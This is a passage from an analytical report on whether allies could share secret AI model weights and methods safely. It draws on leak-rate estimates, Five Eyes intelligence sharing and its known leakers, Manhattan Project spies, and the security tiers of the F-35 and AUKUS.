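| PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
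| The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. For an ally with 200 people who know the project's methods, the highest gives a yearly exposure rate of 0.048, close to the 0.05 assumed for each ally above. The lowest gives 0.0008, or one exposure in about 1,200 years. With the lowest estimate, Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5 per cent chance of exposure. With the highest, the same formula gives a limit of only 42 people. This range is too wide for an alliance to use in deciding whether to admit a member.

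The paper also contained a mathematical error. Within days, the reader nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula works only if the number of people stays the same. For secrets whose keepers die off, Grimes had drawn curves in which the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over the years. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

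The corrected formula still relied on the same data. In the discussion that nmrqip had started, Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general value from three cases that differed so much. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest. Both seem right, but using the lowest was cautious only for Grimes's purpose, which was to show that big conspiracies would fail even if people were very good at keeping quiet. An alliance worried about leaks should be more interested in the highest. Five years later, Grimes applied the corrected model to the pandemic in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but kept essentially the same lowest rate, so the evidence behind it had not grown.

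The most thorough published criticism is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Hagen objects, among other things, that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, so the true leak rate is lower if many others never did. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. In particular, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, when far fewer probably did. Counting too many people makes each person seem less likely to leak than they really were, and nobody knows which error is larger.

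Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Before Edward Snowden produced documents, an AT&T technician and two National Security Agency employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, and little happened. These were failed exposures for Grimes's purpose, but an AI alliance would count them as leaks, because a rival needs only the information and doesn't have to convince the public. Counting them would raise the estimated leak rate.

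Grimes's estimate, however accurate, would measure whistleblowing rather than espionage. The people who exposed the three secrets he used objected to what their institutions were doing and wanted everyone to know. Someone who sells a training method to China has different motives and tries to keep the sale secret. An AI project that did nothing scandalous might therefore have few whistleblowers but several spies. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, so his rate excludes hackers, who can steal weights without an insider's help.

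## What intelligence alliances show

Intelligence alliances offer a longer record of shared secrets than the three cases Grimes used, and it includes spies as well as whistleblowers. The closest parallel to a democratic AI alliance is the Five Eyes, whose members share signals intelligence (information gained by intercepting communications). Over eighty years, some of their decisions about whom to trust with which secrets have gone badly wrong.

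### How two countries became five

The partnership began in the Second World War. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a catalogue of documents declassified by the American signals intelligence agency, includes two agreements from June 1943 between the American army and British codebreakers. It also includes the agreement of 5 March 1946, later known as UKUSA, which continued the cooperation in peacetime. According to NSA, the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

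These three countries joined with a lower status than Britain and the United States. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft of the 1946 text, put the Dominions in a separate category, neither parties to the agreement nor "third parties", the term for outsiders. The United States could make arrangements with Canada after hearing Britain's views, but could deal with the other Dominions only through Britain or with its approval. Early minutes of USCIB, the American board in charge of communications intelligence, record talks about a separate agreement with Canada. The chairman expected to notify the British only after the United States and Canada had settled on acceptable terms.

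The Five Eyes began as a tiered alliance with two core members. A history of shared institutions and empire made it easier to widen the membership. In *The Five Eyes Book*, Vucetic (2024) presents a study written with Hager Ben Jaffel that traces the partnership partly to "imperial entanglements". An AI alliance that needed Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could not count on the same history.

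### How the Five Eyes limit sharing

NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) includes a revised text that British and American negotiators informally agreed on in October 1956. Under it, the two countries would exchange intercepted messages, translations and analysis, and neither could withhold any of this material without the other's consent. They would also exchange methods, but either could withhold a method when its "special interests" required, as long as it told the other roughly what it was withholding. Even the closest intelligence partners thus kept more freedom to withhold methods than results, and an AI alliance could make the same distinction.

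Under the third-party rule, a state may not pass on intelligence without the consent of the state that supplied it. The 1956 text required each party to get the other's agreement before dealing with any outsider on signals intelligence. The two governments also had to agree before telling an outsider that the arrangement existed, although Newsday notes that its existence became common knowledge long before they released the documents.

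A separate 1961 security agreement, which covered classified information in general, went further. According to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the recipient promised to give information roughly the same protection as the sender did and to use it only for the purpose given. This is sometimes called originator control, because the state that produced the information still decides who may see it.

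Governments have also applied the rule to their own oversight bodies, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's permission to see what that agency shared with the committee's own government. An AI alliance would be wise to exempt its inspectors, because a member with poor security could otherwise use the rule to hide the problem.

Originator control of a document relies on trust, because the sender cannot see who reads a copy in another country's ministry. An operator that provides hosted access controls the accounts, so it can enforce its terms directly.

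The partners also divided intelligence into compartments. Under NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), the code word CREAM marked top secret intelligence from deciphered messages. IVORY marked secret intelligence from call signs and patterns of traffic, which analysts could study without reading the messages. Only people who needed the material for their work could see it, after a special briefing and, in most cases, a special security check. Each side kept a complete list of these people and told the other roughly how many there were in each department.

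To join, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to meet common clearance standards and accept the joint rules for handling signals intelligence. Britain would stop cooperating with any of them that broke those handling rules. They could receive only the technical material that the head of NSA or of GCHQ, its British counterpart, considered relevant to their own tasks.

Finally, each country keeps some material for itself. American agencies mark theirs NOFORN, short for "no foreign dissemination" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). The same article cites a CBS News report that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, applied the marking in July 2025 to all information about the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, which would have cut off the other four members. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* still described this as an allegation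 in September 2026.

Signals intelligence now flows much more freely than the early rules suggest. The magazine Prospect reports that sharing is automatic and in real time, and that British and American staff often work side by side with the same data and tools. In 2023 a British parliamentary committee described "unparalleled levels of integration". This makes the partnership more useful, but it also lets one disloyal analyst reach the secrets of several countries.

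### Why NATO shares less

Under UKUSA, outsiders could receive signals intelligence only if both founders approved. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 describe wider groups, often called the Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes, which add European states to cooperate on chosen subjects. These states don't get the Five Eyes' full exchange.

NATO has common security rules and grades its secrets from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, but it depends largely on what its 32 members choose to supply. A country with a valuable source will hesitate to describe it to 31 others. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners* describes BICES, a network that grew out of NATO and links intelligence from a range of partner countries, and Operation Gallant Phoenix, a centre in Jordan where more than twenty countries share information about violent extremists. The centre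 includes many countries but covers one kind of threat. Zelikow and colleagues would similarly organise their circles by the work countries do together.

NATO's members can share less intelligence and still depend on the United States for it. Carleton University observes that they have traditionally relied on American leadership in intelligence, and The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026) lists early warning from satellites among what Europe still needs from the United States. A state can rely heavily on intelligence from an ally without seeing how the ally obtained it. Allies with hosted access to an American model would be in a similar position.

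### Who leaked

Eight well-known cases show how secrets have leaked from these alliances. The cases of Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May, who gave away atomic secrets, are part of the history of joint weapons projects.

| Leaker and years | Leaker's state | Whose secrets | Recipient | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby, 1940s to 1951 | Britain | British and American | Soviet Union | Exposed a Soviet officer who wanted to defect, and joint operations in Albania |
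| Geoffrey Prime, 1968 to 1977 | Britain | British and American | Soviet Union | Revealed how the two countries intercepted Soviet communications |
| Herman Simm, 1995 to 2008 | Estonia | Estonian and, after 2004, NATO | Russia | Passed on classified papers from the ministry he was supposed to protect |
| Jeffrey Delisle, 2007 to 2012 | Canada | Largely those of Canada's allies | Russia | Sold intelligence from a shared Five Eyes system for over four years |
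| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | United States | American, including reports on allies | WikiLeaks, then the public | Released hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | United States | American, British and other Five Eyes | Journalists, then the public | Exposed surveillance programmes and how they worked |
| Cameron Ortis, 2015 | Canada | Canadian and allied | Targets of police investigations | Warned a man who supplied encrypted phones to criminals |
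| Jack Teixeira, 2022 to 2023 | United States | American, including reports on allies | An online chat group, then the public | Revealed assessments of Ukraine's forces and intelligence on Russia and allies |

Courts convicted six of the eight, Manning by court-martial. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963 before he could be tried, but the British government publicly identified him as a Soviet agent that year, and MI5 has since released files that include his partial confession. American prosecutors charged Snowden in 2013, but he remained in Russia and no court has tried him. The leakers' identities are better established than the harm that followed, because governments keep most damage assessments secret.

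Two of these people worked for Britain, three for the United States, two for Canada and one for Estonia. Five of the eight, including those behind the largest leaks, therefore worked for the founders of UKUSA. A US House committee estimated in 2016 that Snowden had removed about 1.5 million documents, though it is unclear how many he gave to anyone. Snowden was an American contractor, but Britain lost secrets through him too. British officials said that files from his collection, which they seized from a journalist's partner, contained about 58,000 highly classified British documents.

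Having fewer leakers does not show that small allies are safer, because the United States clears far more people and should have more leakers even if each person is equally trustworthy. In October 2013 about 5.1 million people held American clearances, about 1.5 million of them at the top-secret level. The table lists three Americans and two Canadians since 2007. To match the American rate per person, Canada would have needed about a million people with top-secret clearance. Its federal civil service and armed forces together employed fewer than half a million people, so Canada's rate in this table is at least twice the American one.

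One Canadian case more or less would change that comparison a lot. The table also leaves out many lesser-known Americans. In a study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans involved in espionage or attempted espionage between 1947 and 2015. Estonia, with one spy and 1.3 million people, would compare very badly per person, but one case is too few to establish a rate.

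For an alliance deciding whom to admit, the total number of leaks matters more than the rate per person. Japan had cleared about 130,000 people under its 2013 secrecy law, around a fortieth of the American total. If Japanese officials leaked at the American rate, admitting all of them would raise the number of leaks by about 2.5 per cent. At four times that rate, the increase would be 10 per cent. This supports limiting the number of people with access more than limiting the number of member countries. The calculation leaves out hacking, which can expose a secret however few people hold it.

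Every count is too low because some spies are never caught, and the error probably differs by country. Manning and Snowden released documents to the public, so their agencies were bound to find out, whereas spies for foreign states try to stay hidden. British police discovered Prime's espionage only after arresting him for sexual offences. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The American record looks worse partly because several recent leakers wanted publicity, and a small ally with weak counter-intelligence may have few known cases because it hasn't caught the spies in its agencies.

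Allies can help find leakers. The FBI alerted Canada to Delisle, and investigators discovered Ortis's emails while pursuing an American case against the phone seller. These cases give some support to the suggestion that allied intelligence services could lower one another's leak rates, although here the largest member was helping a smaller one.

The damage also depended on what each leaker could access. Delisle was a junior naval officer in Halifax, but he told police that he had passed on American, British and Australian material as well as Canadian. Snowden could access British documents from his post in Hawaii. In these cases, the shared systems mattered more than the size of the leaker's country. If the Five Eyes had still limited each member to material relevant to its own tasks, Delisle would presumably have had less to sell.

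Simm's case shows that a late member can bring a spy into an alliance. He began spying for Russia in 1995 and was in charge of protecting secrets at Estonia's defence ministry when the country joined NATO in 2004. NATO's checks on Estonia relied partly on Simm himself. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2010 that an internal NATO assessment considered him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history. If so, NATO's most damaging spy came from a small, recent member, while the largest known leaks from the Five Eyes came from founding members. These cases give little support to any rule based on a country's size or date of entry.

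### Keeping countries out and moving them down

Japan has money, good technology and a location close to China, but doubts about its security have slowed its progress towards closer membership. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese military hackers had broken into Japan's most sensitive defence networks. The NSA had discovered the intrusion in autumn 2020, and its director flew to Tokyo to warn the government. American officials reportedly remained worried a year later that Japan had not done enough to shut the hackers out. Japan's government said it had not confirmed any leak of classified information.

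Japan's laws were another obstacle. The country's 2013 secrecy act covered defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism, and nearly everyone cleared under it was a public official. In May 2024 parliament passed a law that extends clearances to sensitive economic information and to employees of private companies. It took effect in May 2025 and punishes leaks with up to five years in prison. Members of an AI alliance would need similar laws, because many of the people who handle model weights work for companies.

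Legal reform didn't immediately change people's behaviour. In July 2024 Japan's Defence Ministry punished staff over dozens of cases of mishandled secrets, many of them on ships where uncleared sailors had access to classified information. A clearance law also wouldn't have kept Chinese hackers out of a network.

Supporters have called for Japan's admission to the Five Eyes for years. In December 2020, a group led by Richard Armitage and Joseph Nye, two former American officials, recommended that the United States and Japan work towards a "Six Eyes" network. Cooperation has since grown subject by subject. In July 2024, for example, Japan joined the Five Eyes, Germany and South Korea in a public warning about a Chinese hacking group. In October 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's coalition agreed to set up a national intelligence bureau and later a foreign intelligence service. The possibility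 of fuller membership may have encouraged the reforms, but Japan also had commercial reasons to want security clearances, since its companies were missing out on sensitive foreign projects.

Japan seems to face stricter treatment than the founders do. After Philby came under suspicion in 1951, the CIA insisted that Britain remove him from Washington, but UKUSA survived. The United States also kept its membership after the 2015 breach of its Office of Personnel Management. Partners forgive such failures in a country they cannot do without. An applicant has less bargaining power, and members can refuse it without dismantling their existing arrangements.

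A country can also lose access after joining. Luca Trenta, quoted by Seibt (2025), says that Cold War friction arose mainly when Washington thought a member was too close to the Soviet Union or ambiguous about it. In 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia after deciphered Soviet messages revealed leaks from Australia's foreign ministry. Australia founded a security service the following year, and the United States gradually resumed sharing. Australia is a better example than Japan of a threat quickly improving an ally's security.

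New Zealand lost access for a different reason. In 1985 its government refused entry to an American warship because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States then cut much of the intelligence it sent to New Zealand, and in 1986 it suspended its defence commitments to the country under the ANZUS treaty. But New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes and opened a new interception station in 1989. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in *Secret Power* that signals intelligence cooperation continued much more fully than the public was told. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, full sharing resumed only in 2009.

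Washington could demote New Zealand without expelling it because intelligence is shared continuously, so the sender can withhold new reports though it cannot take back old ones. An AI project could reduce an ally's hosted access in the same way, but could not demote an ally that already held the weights. New Zealand's offence had nothing to do with leaks. This should worry smaller allies, because a system of grades built to protect secrets can also be used to punish a member for its foreign policy.

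### Why states share anyway

Stéphane Lefebvre notes in a 2003 article on the difficulties of intelligence cooperation that no agency can cover every subject and place. Partners can fill the gaps because they have different languages, sources and territory. But they hold back when they disagree about threats, doubt one another's respect for human rights, or fear that a partner will let information reach others. As recent examples of the benefits, The Cipher Brief cites the CIA's 2025 statement that it had helped Germany foil a Russian plot to kill an arms manufacturer and helped Austria stop an attack.

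In her 2006 article *Foreign Intelligence Liaison*, Jennifer Sims treats cooperation between intelligence services, which the services call "liaison", as a form of barter. One partner may provide reports while the other gives money, training, political support or a site for an antenna. The ninth ally's offer fits this description fairly well. Sims also warns that a partner may use the relationship to learn about the other service, which is a reason to watch an ally's intelligence officers.

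James Igoe Walsh asks in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010) how states manage the risk that a partner will betray them. A partner might pass on what it receives, or withhold or distort its own information, and such cheating is hard to observe. States with closely matched interests can rely largely on trust. Where interests differ but the gains from sharing are large, Walsh expects the stronger state to demand a hierarchy, in which it provides intelligence, money or protection in return for the right to direct and inspect parts of the weaker state's service. After the Second World War, for example, American officials financed and supervised the organisation that became West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

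Walsh's argument strengthens the case for graded membership, because it suggests that an alliance can include partners it doesn't fully trust if they accept inspection and give up some independence. The Dutch or Japanese government might accept American inspectors in a data centre that runs an American model, but is unlikely to let them into its intelligence service in exchange for better access.

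Under these theories, the argument that sharing is worth the risk is weaker for AI model weights than for intelligence. An ally may be the only country with an agent in a certain ministry or a listening post on a certain coast, so the United States cannot get the same information alone. But most allies have little that an AI project could get only by trading its secrets. The argument is strongest for sharing warnings about attacks or dangerous capabilities, which are themselves a kind of intelligence.

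### When allies withhold from Washington

A partner can stop sharing intelligence. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had suspended some sharing about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because American forces were killing the people on board. Britain has territories there and had long helped the United States find smugglers. According to the CNN journalist quoted in WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025), Britain felt that the strikes violated international law. It continued to share other intelligence.

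The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) says more cautiously that Britain, Canada and Colombia "may have stopped or adjusted" what they share about such boats. But The Cipher Brief reports that Colombian President Gustavo Petro halted the relationship completely.

The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* in October 2025 that they now decided case by case what to share with the CIA and NSA. In *The UK Has Stopped Sharing Some Intelligence*, a commentary strongly critical of the Trump administration, Lautman attributes their caution to fears that Washington would politicise or misuse the information. A Danish military intelligence report described the United States as a potential security risk.

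Just Security plausibly predicts that intelligence cooperation will become conditional and guarded, because no service could cope with a complete break from its closest partners. AlterNet's *UK security officials withhold intel from US as Trump trashes allies* goes further, repeating a claim from unnamed insiders that Britain has ended its long-standing sharing agreement with the United States. That claim is hard to believe while staff from both countries work on the same systems.

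These cases concern how the recipient uses information, and none is a response to a leak to an enemy. The purpose limit in the 1961 agreement gives a supplier grounds to object, but the supplier's power comes mainly from being able to withhold the next report. An ally that receives only hosted access has no comparable power over the operator.

Lawfare notes that Snowden's leaks strained America's relations with some of its closest allies, and that partners' differing cybersecurity standards make it harder to connect their systems. If the United States becomes less reliable at keeping secrets, allies will want more control over what they contribute to a joint AI project, including their researchers' methods.

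### How weights differ from intelligence reports

Most intelligence reports lose value with time. A report on a fleet's position is of little use a month later. Each report also reveals only part of the picture, so even someone like Delisle, who sold secrets for years, could not give Russia the Five Eyes' capabilities. By contrast, stolen model weights immediately give a rival with enough chips the complete product, which keeps its value until better models appear.

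Some intelligence keeps its value. Under the 1946 regulations, the duty of secrecy never expires, partly because an old report may reveal a source or technique that still works. Algorithmic secrets resemble these techniques more than reports, since the owner may use one for years without knowing that a rival has it.

A country that has broken an enemy's cipher sometimes gets a warning when that secret leaks, because the enemy will usually change its codes and the messages become unreadable. Copying a model's weights produces no similar warning, because the original works exactly as before. The first sign of theft might be a rival model that behaves suspiciously like it.

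Weights are easier to protect in other ways. Thousands of analysts must read intelligence for it to be useful, but people can use a hosted model without having access to its weights. Weights are also much larger files than intelligence reports, which makes them harder to smuggle out. An alliance that kept weights in very few places would therefore probably lose them less often than the Five Eyes have lost intelligence, though a single loss would probably do more harm.

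## What joint weapons projects show

Allies that built an AI model together would be in much the same position as partners in a joint weapons project, such as the wartime atomic bomb, the F-35 fighter or AUKUS (a defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States). The partners' engineers learn how the technology works, their companies keep the drawings, and their governments decide whom to trust with both. These projects are closer comparisons than the Five Eyes, because most members of an intelligence alliance receive reports without seeing how their partners produced them.

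The record of joint weapons projects understates the danger of losing model weights, because a thief with enough chips can use stolen weights at once. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 but did not explode a close copy until August 1949, because it first had to build reactors and make the plutonium. Similarly, a country that steals drawings of a fighter still has to learn to make the engine.

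### How Britain and the United States shared the bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill merged their atomic projects in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other. Each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to tell a third country about the work. Because the United States was paying far more, its president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work programme and allocate scarce materials.

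The agreement also set three levels of sharing. Committee members and their closest technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange information freely with counterparts in the other country who worked on the same part of the research. Sharing information on the design and operation of large plants required separate arrangements in each field, which the committee had to approve. In practice, the Americans kept British scientists away from plutonium production.

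Belfield slightly overstates the case in writing that the allies had no part in decisions about the bomb, since Britain formally consented in July 1945 to its use against Japan. But the bombs were American, and a British refusal is very unlikely to have stopped the United States from using them.

Four spies show how the project leaked through both the partner and the lead state.

| Spy | Position | Who had vetted him | What he gave the Soviet Union |
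|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born British physicist who worked in New York and at Los Alamos with the British Mission | Britain | Work on separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal | Britain | Reports on atomic research and small samples of uranium-233 and uranium-235 |
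| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos, hired at 18 | United States | An account of implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by squeezing its core |
| David Greenglass | American soldier and machinist at Los Alamos | United States | Sketches of moulds for the explosives that squeezed the core |

Fuchs fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and became a British citizen in 1942. British security officers had reports that he was a communist but cleared him, partly because his work was valuable. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted Britain's word that it had checked its scientists. He later wrote that he could hardly have taken over the vetting without insulting his country's main ally. An American official would face the same problem with a ninth ally whose researchers arrived with clearances from home.

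Nunn May had been a communist too. He visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times in 1944, but Groves refused to approve a fourth visit because he thought Nunn May already knew more about the work there than any other British physicist. Groves didn't suspect him of anything, but an ordinary limit on access still reduced what a spy could learn before anyone had identified him.

Excluding the British would not have stopped Hall or Greenglass, who were both American. Historians have since identified another American spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer. The known spies there include at least three of a few thousand Americans and one of about two dozen members of the British group. The rate was far higher in the British group, though it rests on a single case, but most of the known spies were American.

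Fuchs was probably the most valuable of them. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but it's unclear how much of that depended on him, since Hall had also reported on implosion. A second source was still useful because Soviet officials feared that the material might be a deception, and they could compare reports from two men who didn't know about each other. This qualifies the earlier argument that a leak through an ally adds little if a rival already has a source in America, since the rival may learn from the second leak which stolen method is worth trying.

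Britain's project had also leaked before the merger. John Cairncross gave the Soviet Union a copy of the 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible, and Fuchs began spying the same year. But the report also helped persuade Washington to expand its own effort. The United States could not have benefited from British research without some risk of leaks, because the Soviet Union already had sources in Britain.

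### What happened when the United States stopped sharing

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). The US Office of the Historian says the bomb's successful use and Japan's surrender a year later led to a "new orientation" in atomic relations. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which prevented the United States from sharing atomic weapons information even with Britain.

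Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime promises. British police arrested Nunn May in March 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, and news of his case strengthened the argument for secrecy.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. Ministers feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs again, and that Britain would lose its position as a great power. British scientists had returned from Los Alamos knowing a good deal about how to make a bomb, but still had to work out production themselves. They tested one off Australia in October 1952.

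Britain had some leverage during these years because the United States wanted uranium ore that the two countries jointly controlled. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have more of the ore and gave up its right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it received information on a limited list of subjects that excluded weapons. The Netherlands could bargain similarly with its chip-making machines, but the British example suggests that supplying something essential may not be enough to get the main secret.

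The law failed to keep the bomb from either Britain or the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, which had stolen the design, tested a bomb three years before Britain, America's wartime partner.

The separate British project gave Soviet intelligence another place to spy. Fuchs returned from Los Alamos in 1946 to lead theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, and kept passing secrets until 1949. His arrest in February 1950 disrupted talks about resuming fuller cooperation. A leak can therefore get an ally excluded, and an excluded ally can start its own project, which may also leak.

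Cooperation resumed in July 1958, when Britain and the United States signed a treaty that let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, which showed that an American refusal to share would not keep it from having the weapon. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the US government keener to pool scientific work.

Not every excluded ally would follow Britain's example. Canada had also taken part in the wartime project and chose not to build a bomb. Britain had the scientists, barely enough money, and a strong wish to remain a great power. An ally trying to develop its own AI would also need chips, and the United States can restrict their supply much more easily than it could stop Britain from getting uranium.

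### Checking Belfield's model

Belfield treats the F-35, formerly called the Joint Strike Fighter, as the closest precedent for an allied AI project. He lists Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway as partners. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) names eight, adding Italy and Turkey. Turkey's omission matters because Turkey is the only partner the United States has removed from the program.

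Belfield also wrongly puts the F-35's initial research and development at $400 billion, which he calls comparable to the cost of a very large AI data centre. In 2003 GAO estimated about $33 billion for the main development phase, and $200 billion for developing and buying about 2,600 aircraft. Later estimates near $400 billion also covered both development and purchase. The F-35 therefore doesn't show that allies will jointly pay $400 billion to develop a technology.

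The partners belonged to three tiers, according mainly to how much they paid towards development.

| Tier | Partners | Approximate contribution | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion | The most influence over requirements and the most posts in the programme office |
| 2 | Italy, the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million | Some influence over requirements and a few posts |
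| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | $110 million to $175 million each | Programme information and a representative in the office, but little influence |

Together they paid roughly $4.5 billion, about a seventh of the $33 billion. They were not obliged to share later cost increases, and GAO warned that the United States might have to pay almost all of them. If the cost of such a project doubled after the allies had signed, their share would halve unless they volunteered more. An AI alliance that needs its members' money should settle who pays for cost increases before it gives them access.

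All eight partners could place staff in the programme office, where they saw technical information and contractors' data. Their companies could compete for work, but the programme didn't guarantee contracts in proportion to what a government had paid. Belfield adds that a partner's tier affected how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) lists 19 governments that have agreed to buy the aircraft, but only seven of them are partners that share the cost of development. Most foreign customers therefore get the product without helping to design it, much as a country with hosted access would.

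The tiers came under pressure because partners expected contracts for their companies and told GAO that the programme could lose political support at home without them. Those companies needed American permission to receive technical information, and GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) reports that officials expected far more export authorisations than in past programmes. GAO had already warned in 2003 that the rush to approve them could lead to inadequate reviews, and that building similar aircraft for everyone would test the limits of what the United States was willing to disclose.

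Even so, an American programme official told Reuters in November 2009 that no partner would receive the F-35's software source code, not even Britain, which had pressed for it and had paid $2 billion towards the programme. The partners could fly the aircraft but depended on an American-led programme to change its software. This is good evidence that allies will accept a valuable system without its most sensitive part, at least when they have no equally good alternative.

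### Where F-35 data leaked

Several thefts are public, though governments have released few details about what the thieves learned.

Some cases involved American companies. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, admitted in 2016 that he had helped hackers in China steal military data from American contractors. The hackers took files on the F-35 and other aircraft. Canada had arrested Su at the request of the United States. Mozaffar Khazaee, an engineer who had worked for American contractors, tried to ship boxes of documents about the F-35's engine to Iran. He pleaded guilty in 2015.

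Others took place abroad. The *Sunday Times* reported in 2012 that Chinese hackers had spent 18 months in the network of BAE Systems, a British company that makes part of the F-35, though BAE declined to confirm this. In 2017, an Australian official disclosed that an intruder had taken about 30 gigabytes of data from an aerospace subcontractor. The company had about 50 employees, one of whom ran all its computer systems, and some of its login details were the defaults "admin" and "guest". The stolen files covered the F-35 and other military equipment. They were unclassified, but American export rules restricted them.

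It's unclear which country's contractors were breached in the largest reported theft. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had broken into two or three unnamed contractors and copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. The main contractors were Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in the United States and BAE Systems in Britain. Lockheed said it knew of no loss of classified information.

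If all of those terabytes came from American companies, the American losses were about a hundred times the size of the Australian one. But size is a poor measure of damage, since losing a few pages on how to defeat the F-35's stealth could do more damage than losing a terabyte of maintenance schedules.

The Australian breach shows that tiers don't address security at subcontractors. Australia's place in the lowest tier limited what its government could see, but it didn't make a small company change its passwords. Australian companies received the work they had been promised, and sensitive files came with it. An AI alliance would face the same problem if allied companies wrote software for the project or maintained its data centres. The United States would need to inspect those subcontractors as well as allied ministries.

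### Removing Turkey

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, after Turkey acquired the Russian S-400 air defence system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), American officials worried that Russia might use the system to gather intelligence on the F-35's stealth. They acted on the risk of a future leak and did not accuse Turkey of passing on secrets.

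Washington could do this partly because Turkey's first aircraft were still in the United States. It could withhold them and any future information, but Turkish engineers would keep what they had already learned. Turkish companies also made more than 900 parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million replacing them as suppliers. Turkey may have lost billions of dollars in work.

Removal hasn't made Turkey give up the S-400 so far. Turkey is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which has some stealth features, and reportedly hopes to have operational versions by 2028 or 2029. It began planning the aircraft years before its removal, but removal gave it another reason to finish the project. The current versions still use American engines.

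Turkey also wants to return as a customer and buy 40 F-35s. President Trump said in July 2026 that he would consider a sale. Under a 2019 law, his administration would first have to certify that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it won't buy the system again, and hasn't acquired other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35. It could waive the ban 90 days later. Some members of Congress object. According to Rep. Lieu's office, they warn that supplying the aircraft without addressing the reasons for Turkey's removal could undermine the confidence of allies that followed the rules.

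Graded membership creates pressure for exceptions, and the proposed sale is an example. The 2019 law makes it harder for a president to grant one, though Congress could still change the law.

### Opening the export rules for AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. One part is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and the other is to develop advanced military technology together. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains that different American laws govern the sharing of nuclear technology for the submarines.

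For other technology, American companies often needed a licence before they could share defence equipment or technical drawings with allies. Congress agreed to exempt most of this commercial trade with Australia and Britain if their export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both countries met this condition, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

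Australia had to amend its law in 2024. People can now commit an offence by giving controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, and some transfers from one foreign country to another need Australian permission. Britain's National Security Act 2023 had created new offences for passing protected information to foreign powers, and in 2024 Britain issued an open licence for trade with its two partners. The three governments thus relaxed some controls on trade with one another while tightening controls on trade with everyone else.

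The exemption doesn't cover everyone in the three countries. Australian and British companies must apply to become authorised users, and their governments help to vet them. More than 700 organisations have qualified, according to the final version of the rule, the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Authorised users can receive classified material, but an Australian or British citizen with another nationality may need a security clearance at the American "secret" level or its equivalent. A British company still needs American approval to send an American item to a fourth country.

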